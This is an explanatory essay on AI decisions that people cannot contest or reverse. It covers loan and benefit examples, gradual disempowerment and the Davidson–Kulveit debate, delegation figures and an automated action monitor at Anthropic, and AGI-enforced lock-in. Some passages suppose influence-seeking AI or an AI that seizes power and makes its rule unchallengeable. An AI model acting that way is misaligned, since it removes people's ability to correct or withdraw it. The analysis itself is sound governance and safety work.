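# AI decisions that cannot be questioned or reversed: future scenarios, present-day systems and proposed safeguards

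## What it means for a decision to be beyond question or reversal

AI systems now take part in decisions about who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. One worry in AI safety and AI governance is that societies will keep handing over such decisions until nobody can effectively challenge one or take back the authority to make them. In a hypothetical case, a woman is refused a housing allowance. The clerk at the benefits office agrees that the refusal looks wrong, but neither the clerk nor the manager can change it. The ministry let its last human assessors go years ago and cannot explain the result. She can appeal, but the same system decides the appeal.

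### The terms

Delegation means giving a system the authority to decide, in law or in practice, even if a person still signs the result. If a caseworker approves every recommendation because they have no time to read the files, the system holds the authority in practice, regardless of what the law provides.

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, get reasons for it, and have it changed by someone with the power to do so. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need only be strong enough to trigger a review. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) starts instead with the institution and whether it lets a person see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial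 second look, and receive an explanation and a remedy. The first, wider sense is the useful one here, because good evidence does not help a benefits claimant if nobody at the benefits office can act on it.

Reversibility concerns whether people can undo a decision, a rule or a delegation, how difficult that would be and how soon they could do it. Entrenchment is any process that makes a delegation harder to withdraw the longer it lasts, for example because experienced staff retire, budgets shrink to fit, or other systems come to depend on the outputs. Lock-in is extreme entrenchment. *What is lock-in?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares several definitions, includes one from Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023), under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. By this definition, lock-in need not be bad, and change need not be impossible,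 only very unlikely for a very long time.

In AI research, alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or a social institution, follows the wishes of the people it is meant to serve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. AGI matters here because it would remove the everyday reason for keeping people trained and employed to make decisions, but less advanced systems can also issue refusals that no official can overrule.

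### Three questions for every case

A loan refusal and a missile warning have little in common on the surface, so comparing them takes some common measure. The following questions are a home-made device for that purpose, not an established test from law or the research literature:

- Can the affected person contest the decision?
- Can anyone change the rule that produced it?
- Can the society or organization withdraw the delegation itself?

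Suppose a bank's model estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, and the bank lends when the estimate exceeds 0.90. It refuses an applicant who scores 0.87. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write the rule for such a decision as approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *x̃* is the data the bank holds on the person, *p̂* is the model and *τ* is the threshold. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead the bank to reverse the refusal by its own standards. First, the data may be wrong. For example, the file may still show a debt that the applicant has paid off, and the corrected file would score 0.93. Second, other equally well-supported models may give the applicant a different result, so the refusal depends on which model the bank happened to pick. Third, the bank may have left out a fact about the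 applicant that would settle the matter.

An applicant who thinks that 0.90 is too strict has a different kind of complaint, about the rule itself, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. European law makes a similar distinction. Under the European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), which covers consumer credit and has applied since 20 November 2026, a consumer whose creditworthiness a lender assesses by automated means can ask for an explanation, put their own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. These rights apply to one person's assessment. An applicant who wins the review gets the loan, but the next applicant is assessed by the same model with the same threshold. If the bank rents its model from a scoring company, the reviewer who overturned the refusal may be unable to change the model. Whether the bank could return to using human loan officers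 is a separate question, and depends largely on whether it still employs them.

Decisions can also be hard to reverse even when the rule or system behind them can legally be changed. A legislature may rewrite a benefit formula for next year while last year's refusals stand under a rule of finality, which keeps a decision in force even if it may be wrong. An agency may have a contractual right to cancel its system at a month's notice but no staff who can still do the work, because of deskilling, the loss of a human ability once a machine has taken over the task.

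Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe similar layers in more general terms in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. On their account, a group can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, and one party can be in control of a situation when another is not. So a parliament that can still abolish the housing system has kept an important form of control, though it will not feel like control to the applicant.

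### Why a challenge can fail

Sometimes the law forbids a challenge, as when a statute or contract bars appeals or closes them after a few weeks. Finality can be justified because disputes have to end at some point. This kind of barrier is at least visible, since anyone can read the clause, and a legislature that still functions can repeal it.

In other cases the law permits a challenge but nobody understands the decision well enough to mount one. The usual technical remedy is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the result, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher." This helps people change their circumstances to do better next time, which researchers call recourse, but it gives them much weaker grounds for complaint about the decision already made. Huang and Grote give the example of a hiring model that would still have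 rejected an applicant if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have offered an interview to a white man with the same record. Only changing race and sex together exposes the discrimination. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of suspect features (ten yes-or-no features give 1,023), and an employer that chooses which explanations to hand over has an incentive to choose harmless ones. Freiesleben and colleagues also identify a logical limit. Standard explanation methods, even when combined with sound intuitions about how a model ought to behave, can show that the model errs somewhere among similar cases, but not that it erred in this one.

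People can still question a decision made by an opaque model. A person who can see the file can prove that it contains the wrong debt without knowing how the model works. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore calls for reviewers to have a guaranteed right of access to the record.

The least obvious barrier is an appeal that exists but costs too much or takes too long. An appeal that takes two years protects hardly anyone when the benefit in dispute lasts six months. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on the danger that organizations win deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. The existence of an appeal is therefore poor evidence by itself that a decision can be contested; one has to know who uses it, how long it takes and how often it succeeds.

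People may also fail to challenge a decision because they do not know it was made. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, writing in the Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, described a scenario for 2035 in which people believe they are in control and freely choose among options, while AI systems determine which options appear. An option may be missing because it seemed obviously wrong or because it was hard to express in code. Cascio thought the loss of agency could be minor if people can override the system and do something "off-menu", but serious if they cannot or do not know that they can.

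### Harm that outlasts the correction

Reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. A bank can approve a loan next month that it refused this month, and an agency can pay arrears with interest. But the arrears will not restore a home that a family lost in the meantime, and no appeal helps a patient who died waiting for one. When the harm is permanent, a right to contest the decision afterward is close to worthless to the person harmed, although it may protect others later. Protection then has to come before the decision takes effect, either through a delay or through a human in the loop, a person who must approve the system's output first. The three questions therefore need a stricter reading in these cases, because it matters whether anyone can contest the decision in time.

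### Where the idea comes from

The fear of such decisions predates the electronic computer. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living underground, each alone in a room, with a worldwide Machine supplying food, music, medicine and conversation. The heroine, Vashti, finds her bed too large, but "complaint was useless" because beds are the same size all over the world and changing the size would require vast alterations to the Machine. When her music later develops gasping noises, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it takes no personal complaints and that she must complain through the Mending Apparatus, which will forward the matter "in its turn". When she asks whether others have complained, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus refuses to answer.

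People also lose their way out when the authorities abolish respirators, which they need to visit the surface. Apart from a few lecturers, they accept the change quietly. By then no one alive understands the Machine as a whole. The Central Committee announces each development without having caused it, yielding to pressure from an unknown source, and Forster does not blame a tyrant. People complain bitterly of each new fault and then get used to it. The story ends with the Machine breaking down and its dependents dying in the dark. This ending probably carries over least well to the modern worry, because a system that kept working could stay beyond challenge for much longer.

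Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), added a mechanism that the story leaves out, which is speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the view that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. Checkers programs of the day could already beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener argued that people might in principle understand everything such a machine does, but only after it has finished, so that their criticism arrives "long after it is relevant".

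Having the power to stop the machine does not solve this, because the operator may not learn in time that it should be stopped. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because they send back no information about where the limbs are. In a more everyday example, a factory owner programs a plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too "fast and irrevocable" to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one they really want. This is an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem. The argument is strongest where events move in seconds or minutes. A decision about a loan or a housing allowance can usually wait a week for a second opinion, so speed is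 a poor reason for not getting one.

The philosopher Toby Ord treats the permanent version of this future as one kind of existential risk. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to a summary on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord sorts such dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them: nobody, some, or most. Forster's world, whose inhabitants worship the Machine, would belong with the ones that most people want.

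Ord's standard is very strict. Even a new dark age would not meet it if people eventually recovered, and no single benefits system or employer comes close. A world run by machines that nobody can challenge also might not be terrible. Cascio sketched another scenario in which people know they are not in control and are content, because the machines decide better than they did. Marcus Foth, another contributor to the Pew collection, called it "absolutely a good thing" to aspire to a 2035 in which the humans now in control no longer make the decisions. But this hope depends on the machines' decisions staying good. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity has done well by trial and error, but that an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to try again. Handing over decisions permanently has the same problem even if it begins well, because people cannot correct the arrangement if circumstances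 change or they come to want something else.

### How this differs from takeover and extinction

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence are enough for this to happen. Discussions of "loss of control" usually concern a takeover, in which a highly capable AI system with its own goals escapes human restraint. The software in the benefits office has no goals of its own and may be working exactly as its buyers specified. The trouble lies in the arrangements around it. There may also be no decisive day on which people could see what was happening and resist.

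Extinction is more clearly different, because people survive in the future at issue here and may even prosper. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent human disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and irreversible collapse, and describe how it could happen without a disaster. People transfer consequential authority to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence, and they stress that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People can still recover as long as they keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. On this view, a society could give people little ability to contest decisions for decades and still be able to recover, provided it could withdraw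 the delegation.

A society could lose the ability to question or reverse AI decisions through gradual disempowerment, in which many small replacements of people by AI add up, or because someone deliberately makes those decisions permanent. Either route could also involve a takeover. An AI system that seized power might well make its rule impossible to challenge, and it would presumably be easier to seize power from people who had long since stopped overruling machines.

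## Gradual disempowerment: authority lost through many small handovers

The ministry in the housing example let its assessors go for ordinary reasons, presumably to save money, and nobody there intended to make refusals impossible to appeal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what would happen if nearly every institution made similar choices. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or trying to. Each decision to replace a person with a machine might make sense on its own. They consider the end result an existential catastrophe that could plausibly lead to human extinction.

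Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described an earlier version of this scenario in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. He thought a sudden takeover was not the most likely way for AI to go wrong. He argued that machine learning makes society better at achieving what it can measure, but much of what people care about is hard to measure. A police force, for instance, can count reported crimes but cannot directly measure how safe people are, so a system that works to lower the count may succeed by discouraging reports. The numbers improve while people lose track of what is really happening. Christiano also described a more abrupt danger, in which training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on how much institutions depend on people, and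 their scenario does not require influence-seeking systems.

### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures are fairly well aligned today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
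3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of control weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where an institution already rewards harmful results, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The drift spreads, because money buys political influence and political influence brings in more money.
6. If the economy, culture and the state all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

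Besides explicit control, such as voting, people exert implicit control that nobody has to intend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labor has stayed near 60% for over a century. To make money, a firm therefore usually has to hire people and sell to people, whether or not its owners care about anyone's welfare. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, supply to customers who can pay because they have jobs too.

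If a minister orders a benefits office to refuse claims more harshly, caseworkers can delay, make exceptions for some families, leak to a newspaper or quit. This resistance is one way bad rules get changed, although it isn't part of the appeals procedure. Replacing the caseworkers with software removes this check, even if the written procedure stays the same.

Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This is a fair point, but it also means nobody has direct evidence of what happens when that control disappears. The argument has to rely on partial cases, such as states that depend on oil revenue.

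### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The outcome could be mild or severe. In the milder case, relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may get richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Labor's share of GDP falls toward zero, and people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income. The economy grows rapidly and does very well on the usual measures, but an increasing share of its activity serves AI operations that have little to do with human needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for making art and spreading knowledge than ever but are marginalized within the states around them.

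In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might stop making resource-intensive goods for human customers, who account for a shrinking share of spending. Some things, including entertainment, would stay cheap, so a person could have plenty of entertainment but still have trouble affording food.

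People's ability to contest and withdraw AI decisions differs between the two conditions. A relatively disempowered society might still be able to take decisions back, since it has resources and perhaps working institutions, but its members have little reason to try while life is comfortable. By the time they have a strong reason, those resources and institutions may be gone. A simplified model in the paper, which draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, follows a similar pattern. Wages rise as automation advances, which gives workers evidence that all is well, and then collapse before automation is complete.

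### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues' chapter on states bears most directly on whether people can contest decisions. It deals with taxes, force and law.

Most governments live on taxes on people's earnings, which gives them a reason to keep their people educated, healthy and productive. Historians have argued that this need for revenue, together with the need for willing soldiers, pushed states to open schools and extend political rights. If AI systems come to produce most economic output, they will also produce most government revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which fund themselves from oil or similar income. Because these governments tax their citizens less, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can spend that income on keeping elites and the army loyal.

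The comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. Dependence on taxpayers may matter more for winning political rights than for keeping them once courts, parties and political habits are in place. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and police, so it has lost only one of the ways of depending on its citizens that an AI-run state would lose.

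A government's reliance on people to use force is another of those supports. It cannot antagonize its soldiers and police too badly, or harm the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders, and the rest of the population can threaten to revolt. Even the harshest dictatorships have needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders. Autonomous weapons and machine surveillance weaken all of these checks, since a government could need far fewer such people and might detect a protest movement before it grew large enough to matter. This part of the argument seems stronger than the part about taxes, because it concerns what rulers are able to do and not only what they have an incentive to do.

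In law, politicians might begin by asking AI systems how to draft a bill, then ask which bills to pass, and finally rely on them to find out what the law already is. AI could also interpret laws and decide some cases. Because AI would make drafting and analysis so much easier, statutes could grow too complex for any person to follow. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials who wanted to review an AI decision might have to use more AI to do it.

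Suppose this has happened and a claimant wants to contest the refusal of a housing allowance. She needs one AI system to interpret the statute and another to write the appeal, and the official who hears it needs a third to assess what the others produced. A person signs the ruling, but nobody in the room can say whether it is right. People already depend on lawyers to deal with courts, but other lawyers can check a lawyer's reading of the law. Legislators could still vote to repeal a provision, but they too would have to rely on AI to tell them what the repeal would do.

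States have good reasons to replace human administrators with AI. Rival countries may gain a military or economic edge by doing it first. AI administrators work around the clock and apply a policy consistently. They also do not take bribes, build private power bases or refuse instructions on grounds of conscience. The result could be less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and elections could continue throughout. Citizens might reasonably approve of each step. But a government that automates administration to remove corrupt officials also removes those who would refuse instructions on grounds of conscience.

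### Why the handovers are hard to take back

A handover that people could easily undo would pose little threat, but Kulveit and colleagues name several pressures that make handovers harder to undo over time.

Competition is the most familiar reason for these handovers. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment or supply chains, firms that insist on human approval fall behind those that don't. A company can also copy a capable AI system for the price of the computing power, while training a human expert takes years and yields only one. Investors therefore have a reason to favor businesses that run on AI, even when a human could do any single task equally well.

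Regulation also favours replacing people with AI. An employer who hires a clerk must deal with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI systems operate in "a regulatory vacuum" by comparison. This was too strong for Europe, which had passed its AI Act the year before, but the tax treatment does differ, and governments that tax payrolls are in effect charging firms for employing people.

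People may also stop acquiring skills before machines replace them. A student who expects AI to assess benefit claims in ten years will not train as an assessor, and an agency that expects the same will not pay for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It makes the forecast come true, because the shortage of trained people becomes a reason to automate. It also does the most to make automation hard to reverse, because an agency that wanted to take the work back would have to wait years for new assessors.

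Finally, growing reliance on AI in any one of the three spheres can increase reliance on it in the others. Companies that profit from AI have money to lobby governments and shape public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. People with close relationships with AI companions have a personal interest in making such relationships respectable. As more work and social life pass through AI systems, avoiding them becomes harder.

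A healthy institution can sometimes restrain an unhealthy one, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden to the institution doing the restraining. If AI destroys wages and the government replaces them with payments, people become dependent on the government just as it stops depending on them. If the government regulates AI-made culture to protect the public, it gains power over what citizens read and say. The remedies they propose, such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, face a related difficulty, because the more value is lost to a limit, the more a firm gains by getting around it.

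### Two firms, with and without human review

Some arithmetic helps to show how strong the competitive pressure is. Suppose that two firms start with equal output. One has staff review every important AI decision and grows at 10% a year. The other skips the review and grows at 15%. These rates are only illustrative. After *t* years the second firm's share of their joint output is

1.15^*t* / (1.15^*t* + 1.10^*t*).

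After 20 years, the careful firm has grown to 6.7 times its original size and its rival to 16.4 times, so the rival accounts for about 71% of their combined size. After 50 years, its share is about 90%.

The careful firm in this example grows much bigger, and customers who want human review can still buy from it. Its disempowerment is only relative. For human review to disappear from the market, something else would have to happen, such as investors deserting the slower firm or its rival bidding up the price of something both firms need. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressures of this kind, but compound growth does not create them.

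The example also assumes that skipping review does no harm. If unreviewed mistakes destroy a fraction *c* of the second firm's output each year, its output grows by a factor of 1.15 × (1 − *c*). Its advantage disappears when this factor equals 1.10, at a loss of about 4.3% a year. After 20 years, the second firm has 62% of joint output if it loses 2% a year, but only 41% if it loses 6%. If the only loss is a single disaster that wipes out half its output, it still ends up ahead, with 55%, but two such disasters put it behind.

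Whether competition restores human review depends on how much mistakes cost the firm. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the bank loses a little interest and the applicant may lose a house. When an insurer wrongly refuses treatment, it may even save money. Such errors can be frequent and terrible without putting the firm at a disadvantage, and competition will then do nothing to restore human review. Successful appeals, fines and damages make the firm pay for its mistakes. An appeals process can therefore weaken the incentive to remove human review as well as correct individual cases, but only if people can use it and do.

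This defense weakens if the AI becomes more accurate than the people who review it, because review then costs money and may add mistakes. A firm could drop the review without harming anyone in the short run, and the case for keeping a person involved would have to rest on something other than accuracy.

### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of this story are really about other risks. In some, the real problem is misaligned AI, and in the rest, power ends up with a small group of people. Davidson takes the second danger seriously but does not regard it as the disempowerment of humanity.

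Davidson accepts that human wages may vanish but argues that people could still have an income, because by default they would own the companies and data centers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income flows to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can make more of them so quickly that competition should push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. Owners would not need to be good at investing, since they could have AI do it for them.

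On this view, owners with money would also remain the main customers for culture and could refuse to pay for whatever harms them. People who fell for exploitative content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

Davidson asks why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control. If they have solved the alignment problem, they have superhuman AI advisers that can truthfully warn them before it happens. They are also few in number and deal with each other repeatedly, and under those conditions rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can settle into stable cooperation. Davidson can imagine all humans losing power even though alignment is solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

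Davidson also argues that because the disempowerment is gradual, people will be able to study it as it unfolds and respond with better knowledge and tools than they have now. The scenario also seems to need AI that is misaligned enough to cause harm but not enough to seek power. Davidson doubts that this middle state would last, because society could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make the next ones better.

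Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent and that refusing to pass control to something wiser could be a grave mistake.

### The replies

Kulveit and at least one co-author replied in the comments. Kulveit's main reply is that Davidson passes too quickly over whom the AI is aligned to. Most people call an AI system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can happen even with such systems, because large institutions will align them to the institution's interests and not to the individuals who nominally run it. For example, if the US government's AI systems serve the government as an institution, the humans in it end up rubber-stamping the systems' decisions. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both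 the state and its citizens would fight.

Davidson asked in return what would make the systems loyal to the state rather than to its leaders, and why those leaders would not notice and change the goals. People may well build in this loyalty on purpose, because they want a civil service to put the institution above the office-holder. A well-designed automated tax system, for example, follows the statute and should reject a minister's request for a favor for a friend. The leaders can then change what the system does only through the official procedure. This is a good arrangement as long as they and the legislature understand the system well enough to use that procedure.

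Kulveit also argues that people can keep formal power while losing real influence. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown in about the thirteenth century. Officials still collect money in the King's name, but he has practically no say over it, whereas the king at that time had a great deal. Human shareholders could similarly receive income on paper while having little influence over how anyone uses it.

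Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British monarchs gave up power peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. This seems right, and it counts against using kings as an example of a loss that nobody notices. It does not affect the narrower claim that a title can survive for centuries after the power has gone.

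Kulveit noted that property rights exist because a state enforces them, so people who live on investments depend heavily on the state. Davidson replied that this is already true today. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said the difference is what happens after a theft. A worker who loses her savings can still earn, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who live entirely on their assets are in the pensioner's position, and they cannot threaten to stop work.

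Kulveit also thinks Davidson overrates consumers' power over culture. People's preferences come largely from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of that culture has a large influence on those preferences. Anonymous social media accounts already influence the views of people millions of times richer than the account holders.

A co-author gave several reasons why leaders might fail to coordinate. Cooperation produces gains, and there is no obviously correct way to divide them. Leaders may also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years and leaving everything to an AI afterward. Once some of them do this, the rest have to match their short-term gains or stop competing. The safer kind of AI may also perform worse, in which case companies could decline to use a solution to the alignment problem even if researchers found one. Another contributor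 to the discussion asked why leaders with truthful AI advisers would listen to them, given how often leaders today choose bad advisers.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the scenario and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. People adopt beliefs that justify their own behavior, including that it is fine for AI to replace humanity. Davidson still thought changes this large were unlikely, but called the threat coherent.

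### How much of the argument survives

The claim about implicit control holds up well. Davidson accepts that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose work they do not need, and nobody in the exchange suggests what could replace the leverage that workers, taxpayers and soldiers have now. The claim about competitive pressure also holds up, though that pressure depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes.

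The economic argument does not show that everyone would be disempowered. People who lose their wages can still own assets, and Kulveit and colleagues say too little about how AI systems would come to own things. Their replies show only that ownership is a fragile basis for power. The step from "most people" to "all people" is the least secure part of the scenario. It requires a coordination failure among a small number of well-informed people with a great deal to lose. Such failures happen, but the argument gives no good way to estimate how likely this one is.

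It is unresolved whether a few owners and officials would keep control of the machines or nobody would, but the woman who was refused a housing allowance could not contest the refusal in either case. The difference is that people who kept control could still withdraw the authority delegated to the machines, although she could not vote them out and they might prefer to keep things as they are.

The advice to wait and respond later is also weaker than it looks, because it works only if people keep the means to respond. Anticipatory disinvestment reduces the number of people who could take the work back, and citizens have less influence over a state that no longer needs them. Davidson is right that people will understand the problem better in ten years, but they may also be less able to fix it.

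### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

The clearest figures come from AI companies, which are handing over the work of building AI to AI systems. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. Yang Chen of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn explains that "leads" means a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the work. By that definition, Claude led under 1% of the work in February. In an Anthropic survey from August 2025, most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

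In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect. That month it screened more than a billion decisions, or more than 370 a second, and blocked about one in 47,000. Yang warns against reading this share as an error rate, since it counts only what the monitor caught. No human staff could read 370 decisions a second, so a machine does the first review, as Kulveit and colleagues predicted for governments.

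People still exercise judgment, but they now do so over higher-level decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 coding sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of gradual disempowerment, because it suggests that human expertise is still useful.

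Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, however, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the company expected human review to become the bottleneck if people could not keep up. An automated reviewer already checked each proposed change. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic could legally switch off all its agents tomorrow, but it would then be competing with other AI companies at a small fraction of its former speed, with engineers who were out of practice.

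Outside the laboratories the evidence is thinner. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) covers research on roughly 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. Companies also offer personal agents that send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. The user can easily withdraw this delegation, at least for now, by disconnecting the account. However, some of the agent's actions cannot be reversed. A shop may refund a purchase, but nobody can unsend an email that a landlord or an employer has read. The recipient may not know that an agent wrote it, and cannot withdraw a delegation that somebody else made.

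These developments also offer an early test of Davidson's claim that the people in charge would notice and coordinate. They have noticed, and some have proposed ways to coordinate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's figures to inform a public debate about slowing down, and adds that they would probably change if companies coordinated on pace. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing comparable data and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan also pointed out drawbacks in Pachocki's main suggested measure, which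 tracks only the first stage of a model's training.

AP (2026) reported in November that the independent evaluator METR had found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can only partly check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

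## A constitution enforced by AI: how permanence could be engineered

In gradual disempowerment, people lose authority through many small handovers, and nobody plans for the loss to last. A government could also make an arrangement permanent on purpose, by building AI systems to enforce it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make this technically possible, because an institution run by AGI systems could preserve almost any set of values and competently pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a shorter version of the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the AI research organization Forethought. He also thinks it reasonably likely that events in the lifetimes of people alive today will shape the future for much of the time civilization lasts.

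### From a written text to an AI enforcer

Suppose a world government wants to ban weapons that could destroy civilization and leave everything else to elections. It begins by writing the ban into a constitution. Governments have long been able to do this, but a written ban cannot settle questions that its drafters did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought of a dilemma created by modern technology, because those writers did not record enough of their views.

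The government therefore trains an AI system to understand the constitution and gives the system the goal of enforcing it. The drafters can discuss borderline cases with the system at length, such as whether a vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous virus. The system can then judge new cases long after the drafters are dead.

Next, the government gives the system power. The AI might run the country itself, or the government could design every military and police robot to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building robots that don't, and to refer disputes to the constitutional AI. The government also stores copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places, so that no fire or earthquake can destroy them all.

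The AI systems that enforce the ban will have to keep learning as weapons change, and learning might alter their goals. The government therefore keeps the original system unchanged and periodically reloads it to check that its successors still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court, as happens today.

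This procedure does not depend on what the constitution contains. Finnveden and colleagues think it could equally preserve democratic decision-making, reverence for a particular religion, or the wishes of a particular group.

### What ended earlier regimes

Many rulers have hoped to found something permanent, but all have failed so far. Finnveden and colleagues name four main causes of these failures and argue that AGI could remove or weaken each.

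Foreign intervention is one threat to a regime's survival. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals. MacAskill notes that even without a world government, territory might become so much easier to defend than to conquer that several rival regimes could each last indefinitely.

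Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems do not age, and MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could have trained a close imitation of himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. But old age may matter less than this example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without aging, presumably because most lose power in some other way.

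New technology can also change what people value and who holds power. Agriculture favored larger and more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end if people eventually invented everything important. They might end much sooner if one power were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it, or if that power banned research that threatened it.

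The remaining cause is rebellion, which usually needs soldiers or security forces to take part or stand aside. A regime whose soldiers are loyal AI systems would not face that danger. It could also use AI to watch everyone else. In 2022, hardware that probably had at least the raw processing power of a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall far enough for a rich society to assign one AI to watch each person. They thought a stable regime would need much less surveillance than this.

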